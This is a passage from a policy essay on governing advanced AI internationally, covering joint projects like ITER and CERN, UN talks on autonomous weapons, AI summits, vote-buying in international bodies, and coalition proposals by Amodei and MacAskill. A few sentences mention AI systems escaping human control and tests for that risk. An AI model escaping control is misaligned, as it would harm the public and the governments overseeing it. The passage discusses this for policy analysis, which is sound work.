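| 7 | 2.6 | 38% | 1.9 |
| 193 | 13.9 | 7% | 5.8 |

By this rule, each new partner makes the project slower and more expensive overall, but cheaper for each member. This explains why governments keep joining projects that look wasteful from outside. It also explains why people who worry about a race dislike such projects, because sharing the cost doesn't make up for the lost time.

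The rule is rough, because it comes mainly from European military aircraft with a handful of partners, and nobody can observe what the same aircraft would have cost one country. The row for 193 members goes so far beyond this evidence that it shows only the direction of the effect. In 1985 France left the talks on what became the four-nation Eurofighter and built its own fighter, the Rafale, which allows a partial test. Under the rule, the Eurofighter should have taken about 60 per cent longer than the Rafale, but both entered service in the early 2000s.

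Some of the extra cost comes from fair-return rules, which give each country contracts in proportion to its payments. The best-known is the European Space Agency's. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, blamed it for fragmenting Europe's space industry in his 2024 report on European competitiveness and recommended phasing it out. ITER's division of parts is a strong version of such a rule. The defence is that governments would pay much less if the contracts went abroad, so the efficient project might never get built. Under CERN's milder version, a company from a country that has won too few contracts may get the work if it bids within 20 per cent of the lowest offer and then matches that price, so the laboratory pays no more.

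### What carries over to AI

An AGI project might avoid ITER's worst problem, which is fitting together parts made by different members. Its members could pay cash into one laboratory, which would buy chips and hire researchers much as CERN buys magnets, so it would not have to combine software written in different countries. An international body that only inspected companies would have even less to assemble.

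Fair return would be more dangerous in an AGI project than in ITER. ITER's members accepted an inefficient division of work because they wanted to learn how to build reactors. Members of an AGI project would also want know-how, and each would press to have its own engineers in the laboratory. More people could then steal the AI or copy the methods behind it. Keeping these engineers out for security would give governments less reason to join.

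Leaving an AGI project would also matter much more than leaving ITER. Any ITER member except the European host can give notice once the treaty has been in force for ten years, but it still owes its share of the construction cost. The Department of Energy requested less money for ITER in its *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request*, while the project's place in American fusion strategy was under review. If the United States left ITER, the other members would lose money and time, but if it left an AGI project, it could use what it had learned to race them to superintelligence.

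Science projects also don't have to restrain anyone. The ITER treaty lets members use technology they develop independently for their own purposes, and most of them run fusion experiments at home. At least 45 private companies are also trying to build commercial fusion, and some researchers think they may reach key milestones before ITER. In the industry's own survey, 89 per cent of companies expected fusion to supply electricity to the grid by the end of the 2030s, which is probably optimistic. ITER would still produce useful results if a company overtook it. An international AGI project would fail at its main purpose if a private company overtook it, unless its members had also agreed to stop that company. Security Council members use their vetoes on that kind of decision.

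Still, rivals have kept working together on these projects when relations were terrible. Russia delivered a giant magnet to ITER in early 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and its astronauts still share the space station with Americans. Governments seem to stay when each holds a part that the others need. CERN's members did not depend on Russia in this way, and CERN let its cooperation agreement with Moscow lapse in November 2024. Joint control of the chips that advanced AI requires might make governments depend on each other in a similar way. But advanced AI might also offer one member the chance to become more powerful than all the others combined, which no fusion reactor or space station has done.

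## How have global negotiations on AI fared?

No group of governments has yet built advanced AI together, so the evidence on AI itself comes from attempts to agree on rules for it. The longest-running attempt concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. These weapons are a much narrower problem than superintelligence, but the politics are similar because the countries that build the technology have the most to lose from rules about it.

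### Autonomous weapons

The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus and add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. In 1995 they still managed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle. They have done much less since. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a Guardian report, the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, though the parties did agree to a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

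Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014 and later handed the work to a group of experts. They adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019 but failed to agree to negotiate a treaty in 2021. In 2023 they asked the experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The last four words allowed both supporters and opponents of a treaty to accept the task. The Dutch chair then wrote and revised a draft. In September 2025, 42 countries called it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

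The UN General Assembly can act by majority, and its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The first resolution passed by 164 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* gives the 2024 vote as 161 to 3, and the campaign's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the 2025 vote as 156 to 5. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for negotiations on rules. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* lists the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as the five opponents, and China among the nine countries that abstained. The totals have barely moved in four years, but the United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against the two since.

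The 163 votes probably overstate support for a treaty, because a government can favour negotiating an instrument and still want it to be voluntary. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, cites a count of nearly 100 countries that wanted negotiations on a binding ban, which is still a large majority of the convention's 128 parties.

### The conference of November 2026

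The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the experts' work. At the start, Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union, and delegates had to continue in an informal format, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Before the meeting, Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* had reported that Russia wanted to stop the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. Because the parties decide by consensus, a dispute over Ukraine could hold up talks on a technology that worries nearly everyone.

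The main dispute was over one sentence, the mandate for the next round of work. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the dispute through the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

| When | What the draft would have had governments do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates |
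| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumably a protocol |
| Later that night | The same, without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold reports that Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and neither remained by the end. According to Anews, the experts now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

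Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference agreed. They have a point, since the 2023 mandate asked only for elements of an instrument and the new one asks for the instrument itself. But the countries that prevented a treaty in 2026 will have the same power in 2028. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, called the result "pushing the can down the road", and Brazil's ambassador said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) was the most pessimistic. The mandate seems to be a small procedural step that required no concessions from the unwilling governments.

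The Geneva result fits Underdal's law better than the collapse of the climate talks in Antalya a day later. In Antalya, the EU could reject a weak text because the Dubai promise would survive. The treaty's supporters in Geneva had no such promise, and the experts' old mandate was running out, so rejecting the text might have ended the talks. Meanwhile, armies were free to keep developing the weapons, so delay benefited whoever was building them.

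Accounts differ on how far the United States was to blame. Løvold describes Americans and Russians gradually weakening the text together. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had stalled in bad faith while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. But the United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument, so it was hardly pressing for a treaty. The same report says South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a voluntary agreement. If Russia had given way, some of these governments might have had to object openly. Because one country's open resistance can hide the reluctance of several others, it is risky to conclude that a body would have succeeded without a single country's veto.

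A majority vote would almost certainly have started treaty negotiations, so the consensus rule was the immediate obstacle. But when majorities have gone ahead with other weapons treaties, major military powers have stayed out. In 2008, governments frustrated with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned cluster munitions through a separate treaty. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch points out that such treaties can take as little as 15 months, but the United States and Russia did not join this one, and both sides in the Ukraine war have used cluster munitions. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

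Treaties like these can still influence countries that refuse to sign. The United States never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, but it hardly used them over the next twenty years. A treaty on autonomous weapons might have a similar effect, though probably a weaker one during a war. A ban on superintelligence could not work this way, because a single project could defeat it.

### The Security Council hears from the companies

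On 23 September 2026 the Security Council invited the heads of AI companies to brief it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions and that democratic governments had to shape them. He asked rival countries to cooperate as they had over earlier powerful technologies. Dario Amodei warned that badly managed AI could endanger humanity. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI, told the members that the dangers were "real and imminent" and that none of them could contain them alone. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported their statements.

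These requests for cooperation did not include a design for a world body. Amodei has also argued for a coalition of democracies, so his appearance at the UN doesn't show that he supports humanity-wide governance.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. He saw no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. He said American representatives would regulate for Americans, and other countries should do the same for their own people. He had told the Council much the same a year earlier.

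Accountability is a serious argument for national rules, since voters can remove a legislature that writes bad ones and have no comparable power over a world body. But national rules protect people only from what their own government can regulate. Kenya can regulate how Kenyan hospitals use AI, but not how a company in California trains it. If a system built there escaped control, or gave one government overwhelming military power, Kenya's laws would do little to protect Kenyans.

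China's public position is nearly the opposite. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025 and regularly says the UN should have a central role. Nobody has tested how much control China would accept, because American opposition makes a binding agreement unlikely. On autonomous weapons, it says it would support a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations considers calculated ambiguity. Britain and France stand between the two powers. Each has hosted a summit on AI and supports international cooperation, but in Geneva both preferred a voluntary agreement on weapons. France tried to build support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules.

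António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further at another Council debate on 24 November. He called for independent oversight, common baselines for the most capable AI systems and shared methods of checking their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The United States could veto any resolution requiring these measures. As with the Baruch Plan, removing the veto would not help much, because the Council would have to make the American government inspect companies that the government had refused to let the UN control.

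### The United States and China on their own

Talks between only two countries avoid most of the procedural trouble because there are no observers to argue about and no blocs to consult. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents, and their governments announced a regular dialogue. American officials call its subject "superintelligence", now the Trump administration's word for AI in general. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control.

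Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that commitment. The new understanding covers far more decisions but is much vaguer. For example, it is unclear whether a person who approves a list of targets drawn up by a machine counts as "involved", which could matter a great deal in a war.

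The details of the incident channel were also still unsettled on the day of the meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump opposed "globalist regulation" in his speech at the same summit, though he later told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). That week, Bessent said that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins".

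Two months is a short time, and a working channel for warnings could be worth more than a long declaration that nobody follows. Still, the talks between the United States and China have so far produced nothing that binds either country. If the two leading powers also stop short of a written rule when they meet privately, the size of the Geneva talks can't be the only reason those talks have struggled. In Geneva, the American delegation mentioned the Trump–Xi discussion of human control while declining to support a binding treaty.

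### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN has made more progress on AI proposals that are less demanding of governments. In September 2024 its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which called for a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about governing it. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed on the terms of both without a vote. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the evidence about AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue is a meeting where every government can discuss the report and compare policies.

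The United States came to oppose the panel, which its delegate called a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay against. Russia, China and many of America's allies voted in favour. The American objection made no difference because the Assembly decided by majority vote. Under consensus, it could have kept the panel from starting work, as a dispute over appointments did to the Security Council's committee on Iran.

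The majority won so easily partly because the panel can't order anyone to do anything. Its reports must inform policy without prescribing it, and its terms exclude military uses of AI, which are among the most contentious. The first Global Dialogue, set for Geneva in July 2026, was similarly modest. It was to produce a summary by the two co-chairs, so governments had no joint text to negotiate or block. They left the search for common understandings to the second meeting, planned for New York in 2027.

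A shared account of the evidence could help governments agree later, and small countries without their own AI researchers may benefit most. But neither body is evidence that majority rule could produce limits on AI companies, because nobody has asked either to impose any.

### Four summits

Governments have also held a series of AI summits outside the UN. The host writes a declaration with the participants, and each government decides whether to endorse it, so a reluctant country can't prevent the others from signing.

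| Summit | Endorsements | Strongest commitment by governments |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | To cooperate on the risks of the most capable AI, which could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | To work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe (ministers) |
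| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, without the United States or Britain | To pursue shared priorities such as wider access, openness and sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations at the close | To cooperate voluntarily on spreading AI's benefits and making it trustworthy |

The summit texts only partly support the idea that wider agreements are weaker. The Paris and New Delhi declarations had two or three times as many supporters as Bletchley's and contained much less about catastrophic risk. But at Seoul, the ministers' statement had far more signatories than the leaders' declaration made the same week, and it was more specific about severe risks. Ranking the texts is also a matter of judgment, since a government that cares mainly about access to AI might consider New Delhi's the strongest.

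Four summits are too few to separate the effect of membership from everything else that changed. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France wanted to attract investment, and India wanted AI to help developing countries. Each host chose guests and themes to suit its aims. American policy also changed when Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit and revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety. At the summit, his vice-president, J.D. Vance, warned against excessive regulation.

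In Paris, the United States refused to sign a statement that it considered too friendly to regulation and international control. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. The two governments had opposite objections to the same text, and adding or removing small countries would not have changed that. A year later in New Delhi, Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI, but the United States endorsed the declaration, which was evidently weak enough to be compatible with that position.

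Companies made the firmest promises of the summit series. In Seoul, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. The promises were voluntary, and each company set its own levels. This small group could go further than the governments partly because no company had to accept another's idea of an acceptable risk. The arrangement has the same weakness as national climate targets, which is that even the most reckless participant sets its own limit.

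### The Council of Europe's treaty

One negotiation did produce binding law. In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico. The convention requires governments to ensure that AI systems respect rights throughout their use, to assess risks and to offer remedies to people the systems harm. It takes effect after five countries ratify it, including at least three Council members.

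The hardest argument was over how the treaty should treat private companies. The EU wanted it to cover companies as well as public authorities, while the United States and some other governments wanted to limit companies' obligations. Under the compromise, the treaty's duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government must declare whether it will apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. The treaty also leaves out national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet in use.

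This is a version of Gilligan's answer to the trade-off between breadth and depth, since different members can take on different duties. It allowed the American government to sign in September 2024, along with Britain, Israel and the EU. It also means the treaty may require little from the mostly American companies that build the most capable systems. Because the duties concern human rights and democracy, even the stricter option would barely address whether anyone should build superintelligence.

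The other governments weakened the treaty because they wanted the United States, home to the leading AI companies, to join. It had no vote in the Council of Europe, where it is only an observer, and the treaty could have taken effect without it, so neither consensus nor a veto explains the concession. The other governments could have overruled the United States, but only by giving up on its joining. The concession won the Biden administration's signature, but a signature without ratification does not bind the United States to the treaty's duties. An administration that "totally rejects" global control of AI seems unlikely to ratify it.

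## Can a body that includes everyone be captured?

A body is captured when it serves someone else's purpose instead of its stated one. This differs from a weak compromise like the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which the governments that wrote it weakened to please the United States but which still serves its stated purpose. A rich state can buy the votes of poorer ones, a bloc of governments can use its seats to shield its members, and companies can shape rules through their expertise and their access to delegates. A body that includes everyone seems exposed to all of this, since it will contain many governments that need money and many that abuse their own citizens.

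### Paying members of the Security Council

Ten of the Security Council's fifteen seats rotate among countries that serve two-year terms and can't stand again straight away. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used this rotation to look for vote-buying. They compared the American aid each developing country received while on the Council with what it received in other years, from 1946 to 2001. Aid rose by 59 per cent on average, or about $16 million a year for a typical member.

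That average is only weakly significant, and a seat might just draw attention to a country's needs. The pattern across years is more convincing. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by how many New York Times articles mentioned the Council. Countries that served in the quietest years got no extra aid, while those that served in the busiest years got nearly 170 per cent more, or about $45 million. Governments campaign for seats years ahead, so they can't time their terms to fall in a crisis. Aid also rose in the year a country won its seat and returned to roughly its old level after the country left.

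UN aid to Council members rose too, by 53 per cent in the busiest years. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, seems to account for most of the increase, and every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American. A great power may therefore be able to use its influence over one international body to gain votes in another.

None of this proves that the money changed a vote. Sponsors usually know the result before they ask for a vote, and most resolutions pass unanimously. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, which covers members' votes from 1960 to 2015, finds that American allies that voted with the United States received more direct aid, less friendly countries that did so received IMF and World Bank loans, and members that voted against it received neither. The proposed explanation is that American voters dislike direct aid to governments they distrust, so Washington pays those governments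 through organisations where it has influence. But friendly governments would often have voted with the United States anyway, so some of the money may reward friendship. Money also seems to help countries get onto the Council. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more aid are more likely to win election.

### Recruiting members for the whaling commission

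The International Whaling Commission is a cleaner test, because its members have argued over one question for decades. In 1982 they voted to suspend commercial whaling. Any country can join for a modest fee, and each member has one vote. Between 1991 and 2006 the commission grew from 40 members to 70. Many of the new members, including landlocked Mongolia and Mali, were poor countries that had no whaling industry and voted with Japan.

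In *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, Dippel (2015) compared aid from Japan, which wanted whaling to resume, with aid from the United States, Britain and France, which didn't. After a country joined the pro-whaling side, Japan gave it about $9 more per person the next year and about $18 more from the second year on. Japanese aid had not been rising before the switch. Aid from the other three donors fell, but it had started falling three or four years before the switch. Those donors may have been punishing countries that sided with Japan, or countries losing Western aid may have gone looking for another donor.

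Paying a small country a set amount per person costs little in total. In Dominica, which has about 70,000 people and switched to Japan's side in the 1990s, $18 a person comes to about $1.3 million a year.

Japan denied buying votes. One of its officials, Masayuki Komatsu, pointed out that it gave India, which opposed whaling, 187 times as much aid as Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which supported it (Scoop, *False Vote Buying Allegations*, 2002). But India has about 10,000 times as many people, so Saint Vincent was getting roughly fifty times as much per person. Small countries usually get more aid per person anyway, so Dippel's comparison of each country with its own past is better evidence than either figure.

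A minister in Dominica resigned in 2000 and accused Japan of "international extortion", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales*. In 2010, reporters from a London newspaper posed as agents of a Swiss billionaire who wanted votes against whaling and filmed officials from six developing countries negotiating for bribes, according to Jamaica Observer's *Japanese vote buying the buzz of whaling meet* (2010). The sting shows that some officials were willing to sell their votes, though the buyers were fake and on the opposite side from Japan.

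Japan got very little for its money. In 2006 its side won a declaration criticising the ban by 33 votes to 32, since a declaration needs only a simple majority. Environmental News Network's *Japanese Aid to Smaller Nations Coincides with Whaling Votes* gives the threshold for lifting the ban as three-quarters of the votes, while Dippel gives it as two-thirds. Japan's side never came close to either. The high threshold protected the ban from bought votes, but it didn't stop Japan from leaving the commission in 2019 and resuming commercial whaling in its own waters.

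### Abusive governments on the Human Rights Council

The UN Human Rights Council, created in 2006, condemns abuses and appoints investigators, which gives some governments a reason to want it weak. The General Assembly fills the Council's 47 seats by secret ballot, with a quota for each region, and a candidate needs votes from a majority of the Assembly. Global Americans' *Two reform proposals for membership in the UN Human Rights Council* notes that the Assembly is supposed to consider each candidate's human rights record.

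Elections to the UN Human Rights Council often give voters no choice. In 2025, 14 countries stood for 14 seats, according to ISHR's *#HRCelections2025* (2025). Egypt won one of them, although its security forces have killed hundreds of largely peaceful protesters and tortured detainees, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Contested elections help only if the voters care about the candidates' records. In 2023 competition kept Russia out, but Cuba finished first in its region with 146 votes while Peru lost, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Russia kept out of UN Human Rights Council*.

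Hillel Neuer, who runs the advocacy group UN Watch, told the columnist Andres Oppenheimer that "the worst regimes seek election more than anybody else". His claim is plausible, because members of the UN Human Rights Council can vote on resolutions, call special sessions and help to choose investigators. It also fits the membership figures. In 2023 only 30 per cent of members, about 14 of 47, were countries that Freedom House, an American think tank, rated "free", according to DW's *UN Human Rights Council puts abusers in guardian role*. Freedom House rated 43 per cent of all countries free that year, so a representative Council would have had about 20. The regional quotas don't explain the gap, because they roughly match each region's share of UN members. But this is only one year's figure, and it doesn't show whether governments wanted seats to protect themselves or for prestige.

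How members vote is better evidence. In *The Backsliding Bloc*, Meyerrose and Nooruddin (2025) analysed 22,911 votes that Council members cast between 2006 and 2023. Democracies whose elected leaders had weakened courts, the press or other checks on their power came to vote more like the autocracies on resolutions that criticised a particular state and split the Council, especially after 2013. Meyerrose and Nooruddin expected no such shift on general resolutions, such as one on access to safe water, since a government loses nothing by supporting those. They suggest that leaders who are weakening democracy at home don't want an international body to get used to criticising it.

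In October 2022, Western governments asked the UN Human Rights Council to debate a UN report on China's abuses in Xinjiang, and they lost by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Argentina, Brazil and India abstained, and Indonesia and Senegal voted against. The next day the Council voted to appoint an expert to monitor human rights in Russia, by 17 votes to 6, with 24 abstentions. Both proposals got 17 votes, and the outcomes differed because 19 governments opposed the debate on China while only six opposed monitoring Russia.

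The UN Human Rights Council has done a fair amount despite its membership. In 2014 its inquiry into North Korea found crimes against humanity, and its investigators have documented the war in Syria since 2011. It also reviews every UN member's record, including China's. Meyerrose and Nooruddin list 22 states it singled out in recorded votes up to 2023. About a third of those votes concerned Israel, which critics see as another sign of bloc voting. None concerned China, Egypt or Saudi Arabia. The list isn't enough to show whether the Council was biased, because it leaves out resolutions passed without a recorded vote and ignores how serious the abuses were.

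A bloc of governments has steered the Council away from some of the strongest states without stopping its work on weaker ones. The same failure would be serious in an AI inspectorate, because the most dangerous systems will probably belong to strong states.

### Companies in the room

Campaigners count the fossil fuel lobbyists at each UN climate conference by going through the list of participants. The Kick Big Polluters Out coalition found 2,456 at COP28 in Dubai, 1,773 at COP29 and 1,602 at COP30, according to UA.News' *COP31 industry delegates outnumber vulnerable countries*. For COP31 in Antalya the coalition changed its method and named 103 companies and associations that had opposed climate policies, so its latest figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Down To Earth reported how their delegates got in:

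| Kind of accreditation at COP31 | Delegates from the 103 groups |
|---|---|
| Extra passes issued by governments | 222 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 203 |
| Guests of Turkey, the host | 45 |
| Official negotiating delegations | 31 |

The kind of badge lobbyists hold probably matters more than how many of them attend. Members of a national delegation can enter closed meetings and advise the negotiators, while most other visitors can't. The Independent's *Cop30 climate talks in Brazil see record presence of fossil fuel lobbyists* reports that 164 lobbyists had government badges at COP30, and that people accredited by governments were exempt from new rules requiring participants to disclose who paid them. In Antalya, Transparency International found that 19 per cent of the people on national delegations had not disclosed their connection to the delegation.

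Lobbyists' attendance proves they had access, but it is poor evidence of influence. The Dubai conference had the most lobbyists of the three and still ended with a promise to transition away from fossil fuels. Two years later, COP30 had about a third fewer, and its main decision left out fossil fuels. The counts also depend on who is classed as a fossil fuel lobbyist. The Hindustan Times article *Over 1,600 fossil fuel lobbyists attend COP30 in Brazil* lists Abeeólica among the trade associations representing the fossil fuel industry, but Abeeólica represents Brazilian wind power.

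It is harder to judge whether carbon-capture lobbyists influenced the talks in Antalya. A record 700 of them attended, more than all the delegates from the 14 small Pacific island states, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Szare eminencje na szczycie klimatycznym. Branża naftowa w zakulisowych negocjacjach*. The failed pact's last draft included a carbon-capture target and suited them well, but Saudi Arabia and Russia wanted much the same text for their own reasons. The notes that lobbyists passed to Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates in Berlin in 1995 are stronger evidence of influence than attendance figures, because people saw the advice reach governments that then acted on it.

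The best-documented case in AI comes from the European Union. In 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system under the planned AI Act. Time magazine published the paper in 2023. The final law doesn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, although it gives their developers separate duties. OpenAI got what it asked for on that point, but other companies and some governments wanted the same thing, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's lobbying contributed.

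Industry expertise may matter more in AI policy than in climate policy. Universities and public agencies can measure carbon dioxide without an oil company's help, but the companies that build the most capable AI systems hold much of the knowledge about them. A world body would depend on those companies to explain what it was regulating, and so would a coalition or a national regulator.

### How many members does it take?

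A universal body can be easier or harder to capture than a small one, depending on its voting rule and on what the captor wants. This table shows how many members a captor would have to win over if every member cast one vote.

| Voting rule | 10 members: to block | 10 members: to pass | 193 members: to block | 193 members: to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 1 | 10 | 1 | 193 |
| Three-quarters | 3 | 8 | 49 | 145 |
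| Two-thirds | 4 | 7 | 65 | 129 |
| Simple majority | 5 | 6 | 97 | 97 |

Under consensus, a company that wants no rules needs only one friendly government to block them, and a universal body gives it 193 to choose from. Under majority voting, it would need 97. China defeated the proposed Xinjiang debate with the votes of 18 other countries, while on the Security Council it could have blocked any resolution alone. To lift a ban already in force, the company would need all 193 governments under consensus but only 97 under majority voting.

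Those 97 might not cost much. The 97 least populous UN members have about 280 million people, under 4 per cent of humanity, so at Japan's $18 a person their votes would cost about $5 billion a year. The estimate is crude because it applies a price that Dippel found mostly among small islands to countries like Norway and Switzerland, which don't depend on aid. Governments would presumably want far more to give up their say over superintelligence than over whales, and rival buyers would bid the price up. Dippel suggests counting both countries and people, as the EU does, which would make the votes of tiny states much less useful to a buyer.

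Votes in a small club of rich democracies would cost more to buy than the cheapest votes in a body that includes everyone, and the club could more easily keep lobbyists out of the room. But a captor would have fewer governments to win over, and would need only one if that member had most of the votes, as the United States would under MacAskill's plan. Choosing members carefully at the start doesn't guarantee much either. Meyerrose and Nooruddin point out that their backsliding states all began as democracies, and warn that the United States, which they count among the founders of the human rights system, may begin to behave in similar ways.

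## Do smaller coalitions do better?

Dario Amodei and William MacAskill would both put a group of democracies in charge of advanced AI. Amodei would let each government keep regulating its own companies, in coordination with its allies, while MacAskill would concentrate the most capable AI in one jointly owned project and give the owners votes.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines advanced AI as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre. Its owner could put ten million on military strategy, ten million on making drones, and so on. He thinks the army of a country only three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, so he wants democracies to build advanced AI first.

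Members of Amodei's proposed coalition would freely share chips and chipmaking machines with one another and deny both to adversaries. They would adopt compatible tests for whether models might help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or escape human control. They would defend each other against hostile AI and refuse to use AI for mass repression at home. Amodei would start with like-minded democracies, then admit any country prepared to meet the standards. He hopes the whole world eventually joins because countries would be much better off inside than outside.

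The coalition would coordinate sovereign states, each "retaining full authority over its own affairs", so it would have no common board whose decisions a member could veto. Japan and the Netherlands could tighten their chip controls together without waiting for a third government to decide. But the members couldn't overrule a government that relaxed its testing, and America's allies would gain no vote on what American companies build. They would have to bargain using things the United States needs from them, such as Dutch chip-making machines.

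Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, had already urged the United States to work with allies to secure a democratic advantage in the most capable AI. The Hoover Institution's summary describes three circles of cooperation: a core group for defence, the countries that produce AI, and everyone worried about the risks. This is more flexible than a single membership list, because a country that nobody would trust with defence secrets could still help to set safety rules. Amodei thanks two of the paper's four authors for comments on his essay, so the two proposals are not independent.

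### Who could pass or block what in MacAskill's project

Forethought's note on the project lists nine founding countries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are part of the chip supply chain. Members would agree to train AI with more than 10²⁷ calculations only within the project or with its approval and supervision. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

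Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent together. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that respect the rules, whether or not they join, and outsiders could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Companies could buy shares but not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as what instructions shape the AI's behaviour or whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

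The table assumes that governments hold every share, that every share carries a vote, and that the eight smaller founders have equal stakes.

| Members in favour | Share of votes | Founders in favour | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | Fails | Fails |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4% | 6 | Passes | Fails |
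| United States and all eight other founders | 67% | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| United States and every non-founder | 85% | 1 | Passes | Fails |

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, and nobody else could make them without it. Any four of the other founders could block it on major decisions. For example, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand, which have about 90 million people between them, could do so. All the non-founders together would have 33 per cent of the vote, just under the third they need to block a major decision, so the nine founders together could overrule the rest of the world.

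The balance would be different at the start, when only the founders had bought shares. The United States would then hold 52 of the 67 percentage points sold, or 78 per cent of the votes. It could pass the two-thirds test alone until other governments held more than 26 points, not counting shares sold to companies. Until then, only the rule about six founders would restrain the United States. MacAskill includes that rule in his summary, but his draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft, the American government could choose the AI's instructions by itself during the period when the choice might matter most. He says he is sure many of his specifics are wrong, and this one would be easy to correct.

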